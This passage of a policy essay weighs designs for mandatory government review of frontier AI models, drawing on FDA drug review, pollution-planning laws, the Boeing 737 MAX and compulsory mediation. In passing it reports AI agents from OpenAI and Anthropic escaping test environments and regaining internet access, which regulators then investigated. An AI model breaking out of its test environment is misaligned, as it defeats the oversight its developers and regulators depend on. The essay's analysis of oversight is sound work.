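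The SAFE draft would have government evaluators test Heron before 1 July. If they have enough time and the test works, they might find the problem before any employee uses the model for work. A stop order issued after employees start using it can't offer the same protection, however quickly it comes.

### Delay

Sexton, who supports mandatory review, concedes that developers release frontier models every few months while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. The obvious remedy is a statutory deadline. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI did not finish in time. Khan observes that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the agency has the capacity to carry it out.

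Under the American AI Security Act's 60-day maximum, if five companies each submitted a model every 49 days and every review took the full time, the NSA would be examining about six models at once. If it had staff for only three, it would miss many deadlines. Worrying results lead to longer testing, so a rule that released a model when time ran out would also tend to favour the riskiest ones. A better rule would allow release by default only if testers had found nothing serious, and would require a written reason for any extension.

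Delay may be more tolerable than developers usually suggest. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which is longer than the initial 30-day NSA review. But a company that chooses its own delay can plan around it and doesn't have to worry that an official will add another month.

### Political misuse

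A president or minister with a veto could punish a company for its politics or reward a friendly rival, and that possibility alone would make companies careful about what they said in public. The Fable 5 suspension is the best evidence for this objection. Sexton worries about this too, but replies that a standing veto over releases already exists, without the procedure that might restrain its use.

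That reply is persuasive about the present American position, because a statute with published grounds, time limits and an appeal would improve on an unexplained directive. It is less persuasive as a defence of the people the bills would empower. The FRONTIER Act gives the final decision to the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, who must consult the department's AI security official but doesn't need that official's agreement. According to Lau and colleagues, House Democrats are already investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the current Secretary's family influenced his decisions on chip exports.

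Anthropic's draft offers much stronger protection, because a judge must agree before the government can stop a model. But the government could not act alone for even a day. A compromise between the two designs could let the Secretary suspend a model for a week or two, after which the order would lapse unless a judge extended it. At worst, a company would then face a short unjustified stop. The judge would still need technical help, because the written record in a case about an unreleased model would come almost entirely from the two sides.

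### Evaluators whom developers pay

Many of the proposals depend on private evaluators whom the developers would pay. An evaluator that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's draft would prohibit tying payment to the result, but the incentive would remain, because there are only about five large developers and losing one as a client would hurt an evaluator's business.

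The FRONTIER Act deals with this more carefully. Verifiers would need a federal licence and would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing. However, the bill weakens this incentive by making verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

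Defenders of private evaluation also argue that the science is too young for a single government test. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that researchers have to build the methods quickly and keep rebuilding them, which suits several competing organisations. Khan replies that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of assessors. Gottheimer adds that outside testers lack the security clearances and capacity to replace government reviews.

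The case for government testing is stronger when the results could stop a model. Competition among private evaluators can improve the tests, but an official who suspends a product worth billions of dollars should not have to rely entirely on evidence from a firm paid by the developer. The government would at least need enough staff to repeat the most important tests.

### Agency budgets

CAISI does not currently have the resources for mandatory testing. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million and argues for at least $100 million a year, a figure the conservative America First Policy Institute has also proposed. If five companies each released a model every 49 days, CAISI would have about 37 models to test each year. Spending its entire budget on testing would provide about $400,000 per model now, or $2.7 million under the larger budget. The $400,000 would have to cover computing time and specialists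 in biology and computer security. Less would be available in practice, because CAISI also has other work to fund.

The effect of underfunding an agency depends on the kind of checkpoint. Under licensing, an understaffed agency delays good models, so developers have a reason to lobby for a larger agency budget. Under a rule that allows release once the deadline passes, understaffing lets models through unexamined, and developers lose nothing. Under a stop-order rule, the agency may never learn enough to issue an order.

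Charging developers a fee would make the regulator less dependent on Congress for funding. Jayapal's plan would fund its regulator from charter fees, and American drug companies already pay fees that support the review of new medicines. A fee of $2.7 million per model would be trivial for a company that spends billions on development. It might deter a small developer, so a legislature could scale the fee to revenue. The agency should receive the fee whether or not the model passes review, and developers should not be able to influence which staff examine their models.

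## Whether required review leads to real exchange or to paperwork

Even a well-funded regulator can spend its money collecting documents that change nothing. It is hard to tell whether AI laws lead to real exchange instead, because their record is short and much of it is confidential. The best evidence therefore comes from the regulation of medicines, pollution and aviation.

### What to count

A regulator could measure engagement by keeping a short record, for each review, of what the reviewers asked, which tests they added, what the developer changed, how long each change took, and where the two sides still disagreed.

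Reviewers' questions are better evidence of real exchange when the record shows how many received a full answer, how many days that took, and whether the answer changed the reviewer's view of the risk. The number of questions alone is weak evidence, because a badly written form also produces many. Added tests are stronger evidence, since a developer has to use time and computing power on a test it had not planned.

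Changes to safeguards or plans matter most but are hard to attribute to the review, because a developer can present a fix it had already scheduled as a response to the regulator. One remedy is for the developer to file its release plan on the first day of the review, so that officials can compare the plan with what the developer does.

The time between finding a problem and fixing it is a useful measure only if the fix works. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI's agents regained internet access a day after testing resumed on a repaired system. A regulator should therefore measure the time until the system passes a repeat test, not until the company announces a repair.

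Recorded disagreements, such as METR's published dispute with Anthropic over an early-warning threshold, show that the reviewer formed its own view. A reviewer that agrees with every developer for years may be dealing with excellent developers, or it may be copying their conclusions.

Such records can show only a limited amount when they cover few reviews. If each review has the same independent chance p of producing a change, the chance that n reviews produce none is (1 − p)^n. Ten reviews with no changes are consistent, at the usual 5 per cent level, with a p as high as 26 per cent. With 37 reviews and no changes, about a year's worth of reviews for five companies, that limit falls to 8 per cent.

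Even if an accurate count shows that reviews found no problems, the reason may be unclear. Developers may have fixed everything in advance because they expected the review, or the review may have been too shallow to find anything. A regulator could find out which by examining a few randomly chosen models in much more depth. If that reveals serious problems that the ordinary review missed, the ordinary review is too shallow.

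### How review becomes paperwork

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described how audits can turn into paperwork in *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the spread of auditing through British public life. Auditors often cannot judge the work itself, so they examine the organisation's systems for controlling it. The organisation then creates records for auditors to check and hires people to maintain them, while everyone else works much as before. Power calls this decoupling. It can happen even when the audit is honest and the records are accurate, because the people who make the decisions never need to read them.

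He also describes the reverse problem, "colonisation", in which staff reshape their work to suit the audit. An AI developer might train a model to do well on a benchmark that officials like, or drop an informative test because its results are hard to explain.

Frontier AI laws are exposed to both problems because they rely heavily on frameworks and summaries that developers write themselves. The Illinois audit, for instance, mainly checks whether a company followed its own rules. A simple test for decoupling is whether the launch date, the safeguards or the training plan would have been different without the document. Outsiders can seldom tell, but an auditor with access to dated drafts and meeting records could.

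Power's book explains how paperwork can displace scrutiny, but it does not measure how often this happens. Writing a plan can change a company's behaviour even if no official reads it closely, because someone has to look at the problem to write about it. Evidence from American factories partly supports this.

### Europe's requests for information

The EU's AI Office began with informal discussions. According to the European Commission, in the year before the office's enforcement powers took effect, it received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" to improve how they assessed and reduced risks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes the approach in this period as very cooperative. These talks may have changed a good deal, but there is no public record of which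 practices improved.

The European Commission's access to models depended on developers' goodwill. CNA's *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cybersecurity model* reported that in May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet covered access. Those meetings concerned Mythos, and The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the Commission's spokesman avoiding the question of whether it had asked for access. Counting the meetings would therefore overstate the engagement between the Commission and Anthropic.

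The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others covered copyright and training data and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries nor joined the informal dialogues. Companies that had talked to the office early apparently benefited slightly, because they did not receive the copyright requests.

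The office then asked about the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken out of test environments. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the office had found the two companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient. If so, the office had read the documents closely enough to see what was missing, rather than just filing them.

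On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, explained why in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had filed incident reports, but officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The reporting duty was therefore producing reports, but the office could not tell from them how many incidents had occurred or which had affected Europe.

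*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response to the incidents. This is the right question for measuring engagement, but it came 108 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had already announced new monitoring rules by then, so officials could check those changes but could hardly claim to have caused them.

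The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company over the incidents.

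Proceedings would raise the question of whether the AI Act covers a model still in internal testing. The Act exempts some research, but Bloomberg's sources suggest that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during that research. If the Commission loses this argument, companies will still choose whether to disclose much of the most important information about internal testing.

### California's confidential record

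California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but outsiders know little about what it has produced. If five large developers sent their summaries of internal risk every quarter, the state's Office of Emergency Services would have received about 15 by early autumn. The office has not said publicly how many arrived, whether anyone replied, or whether any developer changed anything in response.

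Confidentiality prevents a fair judgement of whether required review leads to real exchange. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Even legislators may receive redacted versions, according to CalMatters (2025). The office could be questioning developers closely or ignoring their reports, and the public record would look the same. A yearly count of questions, replies and changes, without company names, would reveal much more at little risk to security.

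*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by a group led by Scott Singer, describes what SB 53 is supposed to achieve. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies then verify the companies' claims. The evidence is meant to inform later policy, so on this view SB 53 can succeed without changing any particular launch if officials learn enough to write better rules. According to the report, however, California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and better information about serious incidents.

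California has already begun to reconsider SB 53. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported in September that the law sets a high bar for which incidents companies must report. Governor Newsom ordered agencies to recommend how to extend incident reporting to a range of cases in which developers lose control of a model. He also wanted proposals for outside evaluators and for independent checks on companies' frameworks. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that the state published recommendations on 18 November that included safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

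This is the clearest policy change since the law took effect, but incidents that companies and journalists had made public seem to have prompted it. No public source attributes it to a confidential report filed under SB 53. California also has not announced a fine under the law, as far as public accounts show.

Outsiders can at least grade the documents that companies publish, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that developers may redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. Stelling and colleagues scored company policies before SB 53 took effect. Scoring the current frameworks by the same criteria would show whether the law has made them more precise or more cautious.

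The table sets the public record of these two regimes beside METR's voluntary research project at Anthropic.

| Measure | EU AI Office | California | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Several rounds; replies under assessment | Not public | Staff interviews and internal data over 11 weeks |
| Tests added | None known | Not public | METR's own study of research speed |
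| Changes attributed to the review | None known | Not public | None known |
| Time from finding to fix | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Disagreements | Volunteered documents reportedly judged insufficient | Not public | Dispute over a capability threshold published |

METR's project has the fullest public record, although no law required it. This is partly because METR exists to publish research, while regulators have duties of confidentiality. But the comparison also shows that a legal duty to report does not by itself produce an exchange the public can see.

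### Scheduled meetings in drug review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has good data on what happens when a regulator must talk to companies during a review. The agency reviews new drug applications in cycles. If it declines to approve a drug, it lists the deficiencies, and the company can resubmit, which starts another cycle.

In October 2012 the FDA began a programme for novel drugs and biological products that added scheduled exchanges between reviewers and companies to the first review cycle. Reviewers tell the company about significant problems midway through the review, then meet with it near the end to discuss what remains unresolved. The review clock starts 60 days after submission, which gives both sides more time.

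For FDA's *Assessment of the Program for Enhanced Review Transparency and Communication* (2017), an independent contractor observed meetings, studied review documents and interviewed both the agency and the applicants. The assessment compares the results with applications from the previous five years.

| | Before the programme | Under the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 219 | 171 |
| Approved in the first cycle, all | 54.8% | 79.5% |
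| Approved in the first cycle, priority review | 71.8% | 90.1% |
| Approved in the first cycle, standard review | 45.4% | 70.0% |
| Median time to first decision, priority | 6.0 months | 7.9 months |
| Median time to first decision, standard | 10.0 months | 12.0 months |

The rise of 24.7 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, and a change in the mix of applications explains little of it. Priority applications, which succeed more often, rose from 36 per cent of the total before the programme to 47 per cent under it. If the mix had not changed, the new approval rates would still have given an overall rate of about 77 per cent.

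The comparison is still weaker than an experiment because the FDA did not randomly assign applications to the old and new systems. Companies may have learned to prepare better applications, or reviewers may have become more willing to approve them. A first-cycle approval also doesn't prove that a drug is safe. The figures support the more limited conclusion that scheduled exchanges can help companies and reviewers settle solvable problems sooner.

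Other results fit this explanation. When a company submits major new material during a review, the FDA can extend its deadline. The share of applications with an extension that won approval in the first cycle rose from 60 per cent before the programme to 90 per cent under it. Applicants also valued hearing about problems while they could still respond. However, applications with major deficiencies at the late meeting had lower approval rates than average.

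The programme may have saved time overall. For every 100 standard applications, it added about 200 months of waiting in total, but about 25 more applications succeeded without a second cycle. If the programme caused all of that improvement, it saved time as long as a second cycle would have taken more than about eight months.

Required exchange can become paperwork for the regulator too, and much of the extra work in this programme fell to reviewers. The contractor found that preparing for meetings took primary reviewers away from the review, and review teams warned that further duties might lead to missed deadlines or less thorough work. Pink Sheet's *PDUFA V Reviews Are ‘Best Ever’ For Some Sponsors, Maybe Not FDA* reported that, at the interim stage, FDA officials questioned the programme's impact and suggested that some late meetings could be skipped.

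An AI regulator could use a shorter version of the timetable. In a 30-day review, testers might send the developer a written list of serious concerns on day 15 and meet with them on day 25. The contractor's smaller recommendations would also apply, such as setting a target date for every information request and confirming when an answer is complete.

Reviewing an AI model differs from reviewing a drug mainly because a developer can retrain the model between two meetings, while a drug's formula stays the same during FDA review. Reviewers would therefore need to establish at each meeting which version of the model they were discussing. The FDA can also refuse approval, so a company has a strong reason to answer its questions. European and Californian officials receive reports, but a developer doesn't need their approval to launch a model and so has less reason to resolve every concern first.

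### Pollution plans

Laws requiring factories to plan pollution cuts are a closer comparison for the reporting laws. Fourteen American states introduced such laws in the early 1990s, an approach scholars call management-based regulation. Each plant had to study its production processes and write down goals and procedures for reducing toxic pollution, but the state did not prescribe the methods or the size of the cut. Frontier AI laws similarly let each developer write its own framework.

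Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes at plants subject to the planning laws with changes at other plants. In simple terms, the estimated effect is

(change at plants with a planning duty) − (change at plants without one).

Bennear compared changes at plants that had a planning duty with changes at plants that did not, to subtract improvements that would have happened anyway, such as those from new technology available in every state. Plants with the duty reduced the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a process so that it produced less waste. Scholars usually cite a difference of roughly 30 per cent, which faded after about six years.

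The result seriously challenges the view that company-written plans are mere paperwork. A plausible explanation is that wasted chemicals cost money, and managers found savings when they had to look. But states with planning laws may have differed in other ways that affected pollution, and the plants reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of similar plans, points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported pollution, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. AI incident reports have the same problem, since a rise could mean that models are causing more incidents, or that companies are looking harder and reporting more honestly.

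Some AI safeguards are inexpensive, like the low-cost changes that save a factory money. A developer that lists which of its tests are monitored may find a gap like the one before the Hugging Face attack and close it in days. Planning alone is much less likely to lead a company to take measures that cost it money and may help a rival, such as delaying a launch or keeping a useful model from its own researchers.

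AI also lacks a public measure like the annual inventory of toxic releases. Researchers could track pounds of chemicals each year at thousands of plants, but there are only about five leading AI developers and no agreed unit for measuring danger. Even if SB 53 worked as well as the pollution laws, a study of this design could not detect the effect.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how review can fail when a regulator delegates much of it to the company being reviewed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees carry out many checks on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

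Both accidents involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing designed it to move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at high speed. During flight testing in 2016, the company extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly.

The FAA officials who set the pilot training requirements in 2017 did not know about this extension, and MCAS did not appear in the pilots' manual. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. Boeing and the FAA had exchanged documents throughout, but some decision-makers were judging an earlier design.

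Company pressure made the problem worse. The House transportation committee's September 2020 report cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. Delegation can put people who understand a product in charge of checking it, but it is of limited use if they fear the consequences of reporting a problem.

The FAA's legal power did not prevent the second accident. After the first crash, the agency estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. It issued instructions to pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came 132 days after the first. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after many other countries had done so.

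This is a single case, chosen because it went badly, so it doesn't show how often delegated review fails. The FAA had relied on company employees for decades while flying became very safe. But the case does show a weakness that AI reviewers could easily share, since developers keep changing a model after its evaluation. Developers should have to send the same evaluator a dated list of changes, and the evaluator should decide which tests to repeat.

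Relying on a company's own employees for required safety reviews is riskier in AI than in aviation. Aircraft designs have to meet long-established engineering standards, and a crash is impossible to overlook. AI lacks comparable standards, and harm from a model may go unnoticed for weeks. The developer may also be the only one with the logs that explain the harm.

### Conditions for real exchange

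Drug review and the 737 MAX both suggest that a reviewer needs expertise comparable to the company's. FDA teams could discuss clinical results and manufacturing in detail, while the FAA did not understand MCAS well enough to question Boeing's assumptions. Before the EU AI Office's enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the non-profit Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

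etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure environments in which to test advanced models itself. This matters more than the number of staff, because officials who can repeat a test do not have to accept the developer's description of it. The pool of experts is small, however, and AI companies are recruiting from it too. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined California's emergency office, bringing it useful knowledge, but another has joined Anthropic and an adviser has gone to OpenAI.

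Timing also affects whether review leads to real exchange. The FDA's midpoint exchange came while a company could still supply more evidence, whereas FAA officials set training requirements for the 737 MAX without knowing that the design had changed. Among the AI cases, METR's embedded team at Anthropic is best placed to intervene early because it can follow models before release. CAISI also tests some models before release, and its findings have led companies to patch safeguards. The Commission asked about the summer's incidents too late to affect the tests that caused them, but the answers could still influence later tests.

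If both sides had to reply in writing, neither could let a question go unanswered. The FDA contractor found that explaining proposed changes to a drug's label helped each side understand the other and reduced negotiating time. In Europe, developers that receive a request risk fines for misleading answers, but the AI Office has no general deadline for telling them whether their answers are good enough. California doesn't require officials to respond to the quarterly summaries. METR's agreement with Anthropic lets METR publish its own conclusions, which makes a disagreement visible but doesn't oblige Anthropic to act on it.

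Written replies can also become routine paperwork that nobody uses. The FDA's experience with overworked reviewers suggests requiring them only for problems that could affect a decision. For each one, the developer would state what it will change and by when, or explain why it will change nothing. The reviewer would then record whether it accepts the explanation, and even a few such exchanges would show more about the review than a long general policy would.

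The last condition is that the developer expects the regulator to impose consequences. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the largest EU fine equals about 11 days of revenue, and California's largest fine for one violation equals about 26 minutes. The EU fine is large enough to influence a decision, but the Commission has not yet shown that it will impose one. The FAA's delay after the first 737 MAX crash shows that companies and the public cannot assume a regulator will act, even when the danger is known.

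The pollution study complicates this condition, because plants improved even though the law did not set how much pollution they had to cut. AI companies have also patched flaws that CAISI found without the threat of a fine. In both cases the change probably helped the company as well as the public. A consequence is really tested when a finding calls for an expensive change, such as postponing a launch. OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, so officials can affect a launch. But neither side has published a test result that explains the request.

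## Whether being reviewed looks like weakness or routine

When OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, its customers could not tell whether officials had found a fault or only wanted time to look for one. One argument for compulsory checkpoints is that they would end such guessing. If asking for review suggests trouble, requiring every developer to undergo it should remove that suggestion, because review would no longer set any of them apart.

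### What a request for review reveals

The numbers in this example are illustrative and not drawn from data on AI companies. Suppose developers finish 100 models, and 20 of them have a serious problem that the developer knows about or suspects. Review is voluntary. Developers ask for a review of 60 per cent of the models with a problem, perhaps because they want help or legal cover, and 10 per cent of the others.

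| | Models with a serious problem | Models without one | Chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer asks for review | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Developer does not ask | 8 | 72 | 10% |
| Law requires review of every model | 20 | 80 | 20% |

An observer who sees a request should raise the estimated chance of a serious problem from 20 to 60 per cent. If every developer must submit its model, the observer learns nothing from the submission and should keep the estimate at 20 per cent.

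The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If p is the share of models with a problem, a the share of their developers who ask for review, and b the share of other developers who ask, then

P(problem | request) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

For a given p, only the ratio of a to b matters. In the example the ratio is six, so a request multiplies the odds of a problem by six, from 1:4 to 6:4. Under a universal duty, a and b both equal one, so the odds do not change.

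Suspicion can reinforce itself under a voluntary scheme. If developers of sound models notice that requesting a review looks bad, fewer of them will do it. If the share of them who request one falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the chance that any given request comes from a developer whose model has a problem rises to 88 per cent. That gives the developers of sound models who still ask even more reason to stop.

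By the same formula, voluntary review could solve the problem without a law. If 60 per cent of the developers of sound models also asked for review, a request would again carry no information. Something like this may already have happened with CAISI, which has testing agreements with five large developers. A customer who hears that CAISI tested a model from one of these companies has little reason to suspect that model in particular.

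A universal duty also makes some sound developers look riskier for a time. In the example, a developer that did not ask for review looked fairly safe, with a 10 per cent chance of a problem. Under the duty, the same developer looks average until its results arrive.

Few real review duties apply to every model, so people can infer something about a model from the condition that brought it under review. If the condition is a compute threshold, they can infer that the model is large. The voluntary federal review window in the United States covers models that score high enough on a secret hacking test, so entering it suggests that a model is very capable, which a developer might want customers to know. The EU AI Office sent copyright requests to more than 30 companies, which revealed little about any one of them, but its later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic alone would not look routine to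 people reading the news.

### Delays, halts and volunteers

Starting a compulsory review may not raise the suspicion that asking for one used to, but extending it can. Suppose, again for illustration, that officials review all 100 models, 20 of which have a serious problem, for 30 days and can then ask for more time. They extend 70 per cent of the reviews of models with a serious problem and 10 per cent of the others. That makes 22 extensions, 14 of them for models with a problem, so a customer who learns of an extension should infer a 64 per cent chance of a problem. If the review ends on time, the chance is 8 per cent.

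Officials could make an extension weaker evidence of a problem by also extending some reviews at random. If they extended 30 per cent of those that would otherwise end on time, the chance that an extension reflected a problem would fall to 35 per cent. But about 22 sound models would each wait longer for no reason specific to them, which is a lot of delay to spare some developers embarrassment. Developers could avoid this extra delay by announcing launch dates only after the review ends, with officials keeping extensions confidential until then so that customers don't know about them and can't read much into them.

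Unlike the start of a review, a halt should be made public, because customers need to know if a model is dangerous. A universal duty is meant to stop people from treating the start of a review as a finding, and hiding actual findings would be a mistake. People are most likely to speculate about motives when a halt targets a single firm, as the suspension of Fable 5 did.

Some developers may want review because it makes them look strong. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed how this can work in hiring. Employers cannot observe ability directly, but a degree can signal it even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as more able workers find the degree easier to earn.

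Volunteering for an outside review can signal that an AI developer is sound if the review costs more for a developer with something to hide. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $100 million and a demanding public review costs a sound developer $20 million. A developer with a serious problem would face $150 million in repairs and delays once the testers found it. The sound developer would gain $80 million by volunteering and the other would lose $50 million, so only sound developers would volunteer, and a request for review would be good news about the developer.

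Spence's result and the earlier example lead to opposite conclusions because the developers want different things from the review. A confidential review that offers help attracts developers in difficulty, while a demanding review with published results attracts those that expect to pass. Anthropic's decision to give METR employee-like access and the right to publish looks more like an attempt to show confidence than a request for help. A legal minimum would still allow this, since a company could offer more than the law required.

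In 1981 two economists, working separately, found a reason for silence to look bad. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* both study sellers who can prove their quality but may choose to say nothing. Imagine five developers with safety scores from 1 to 5, which each can prove at no cost:

1. If all five stay silent, buyers assume the average score, 3. The developers with 4 and 5 do better by publishing.
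2. Buyers then assume that the silent developers average 2, so the one with 3 publishes.
3. The average of the remaining two is 1.5, so the developer with 2 publishes.
4. Only the developer with a score of 1 is left, and its silence identifies it.

AI doesn't meet the Grossman and Milgrom conditions, under which companies would disclose everything without a law. Developers cannot easily prove how safe a model is. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, differed by a factor of 24 depending on how it scored cheating. Buyers also don't know which tests a company has run, so they can't tell whether a silent company has a bad result or no result. Wiblin's *The Congress that could decide AI* suggests that Congress ask companies under oath whether they have withheld any safety test results out of embarrassment.

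Requiring developers to take a test and obtain a result would fix part of this problem, because buyers would know that the result existed. It would fix much less if the result were secret, which is also why buyers can learn little from the current federal review.

### Compulsory mediation in civil courts

The closest tested case comes from civil courts. In mediation, a neutral person helps the two sides of a lawsuit look for a settlement, and either side can refuse to settle. Lawyers have long worried that whoever proposes talks appears to doubt their own case. If the court orders both sides to attend, neither has to propose talks.

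*ADR and Civil Justice* (2018), a report by the Civil Justice Council, an official advisory body in England and Wales, set out the goal of a system in which offering mediation would be normal, "far from being a sign of weakness". It did not measure how such offers were seen at the time. The report opposed blanket compulsion and preferred to start with a procedure from British Columbia that triggers mediation without court intervention, though someone still has to make the first move.

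#### Ontario

Ontario made mediation compulsory for many civil cases in Toronto and Ottawa on 4 January 1999. *Evaluation of the Ontario Mandatory Mediation Program (Rule 24.1)* (Hann, Baar and colleagues, 2001) covers the first 23 months, using records of about 23,000 cases, reports on more than 3,000 mediations and nearly 3,000 questionnaires from litigants, lawyers and mediators.

About four in ten mediated cases settled completely at the session or within seven days. In Toronto, 25 per cent of cases ended within six months of the first defence, compared with 15 per cent in a control group from before the rule. A substantial majority of litigants and lawyers were satisfied and said they would use mediation again given the choice. Ontario made the rule permanent in July 2001, according to the Ontario Ministry of the Attorney General's *Fact Sheet*. In January 2010 it extended the rule to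 all cases begun in Ottawa, Toronto and Essex, according to the Canadian Forum on Civil Justice.

One questionnaire item comes close to the argument about weakness. In Ottawa 73 per cent of litigants, and in Toronto 60 per cent, agreed that a benefit of compulsion was that the two sides began negotiating earlier than they otherwise would have. They may have been glad that the rule spared them from making the first approach, or they may just have liked starting earlier. The evaluation's summary has figures on satisfaction, fairness and cost but none on whether anyone felt mediation made them look weak.

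The difference between Ottawa and Toronto suggests that people accept compulsory mediation more readily once they are used to it. Ottawa had already required mediation for two years, while Toronto had run only a small voluntary pilot. In Ottawa, 79 per cent of lawyers and litigants thought their own case was suitable for mediation, compared with 61 per cent in Toronto. Among lawyers, 22 per cent in Ottawa would have preferred a later session, compared with 54 per cent in Toronto. But parties also chose their own mediator more often in Ottawa, in 82 per cent of mediations compared with 53 per cent in Toronto, so familiarity may not be the cause.

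#### England

Central London County Court ran a pilot that automatically referred cases to mediation but let the parties object. *Twisting arms* (2007), by the law professor Hazel Genn and her colleagues, evaluated the pilot and a voluntary scheme. One or both sides objected in about 80 per cent of the pilot's cases, according to the New Law Journal.

The 80 per cent figure counts cases in which at least one side objected, so the share of litigants who objected could be lower. If each side had the same chance q of objecting and decided independently, the chance of at least one objection would be 1 − (1 − q)², which equals 80 per cent when q is about 55 per cent. The result still counts against the argument about weakness, because most cases drew an objection even though the court had made the proposal and neither side could look weak by suggesting talks.

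Later English pilots had similar results. From September 2019, the courts service of England and Wales (HMCTS) gave parties in claims of up to £500 an automatic mediation appointment unless they opted out. The Law Gazette reported that about as many people avoided mediation as when they had to opt in, although an HMCTS manager had assumed that more cases would go ahead. In May 2021, HMCTS also switched from opt-in to opt-out mediation for larger online claims brought by people without lawyers. According to its own evaluation, the share of these cases referred to mediation rose only from 17 to 21 per cent.

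If fear of proposing talks had been the main obstacle, removing the need to propose them should have made a larger difference. Many people seem to have had other reasons to refuse, such as confidence that they would win. But the evidence comes mostly from small claims, and a lawyer negotiating over millions may worry more about looking weak.

England then made mediation compulsory for most small claims in 2024. The parties must attend a free one-hour telephone appointment, in which the mediator speaks to each side separately. From August 2024 to August 2025, courts referred 81,206 cases and mediators dealt with 56,268 of them, of which 19,536, or about 35 per cent, settled, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Mediation* (2026). In 2021, when most parties could still avoid mediation, the service conducted 20,831 mediations and settled 55 per cent of them, according to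 the Kluwer Mediation Blog's *A Nudge to Mediate* (2023).

The compulsory scheme had a lower settlement rate but produced roughly 70 per cent more settlements than the 11,500 or so implied by the 2021 figures. If the cases that would have gone to mediation anyway still settled at 55 per cent, the 35,000 or so additional mediations settled at about 23 per cent. This estimate is rough because the mix and number of claims also changed. The lower rate does not prove that compulsion failed, since the rate in the voluntary scheme at Central London also fell, from 62 per cent in 1998 to below 40 per cent in 2000 and 2003.

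Lawyers at DAC Beachcroft have come to accept compulsory mediation for small claims. In *Compulsory small claims mediation update*, Fuller, Allchorne and colleagues (2026) write that the sceptics were perhaps too cautious, and that about a quarter of one type of claim settles during the mediation call. Their account reflects one firm's experience, and it covers results rather than whether anyone felt weak.

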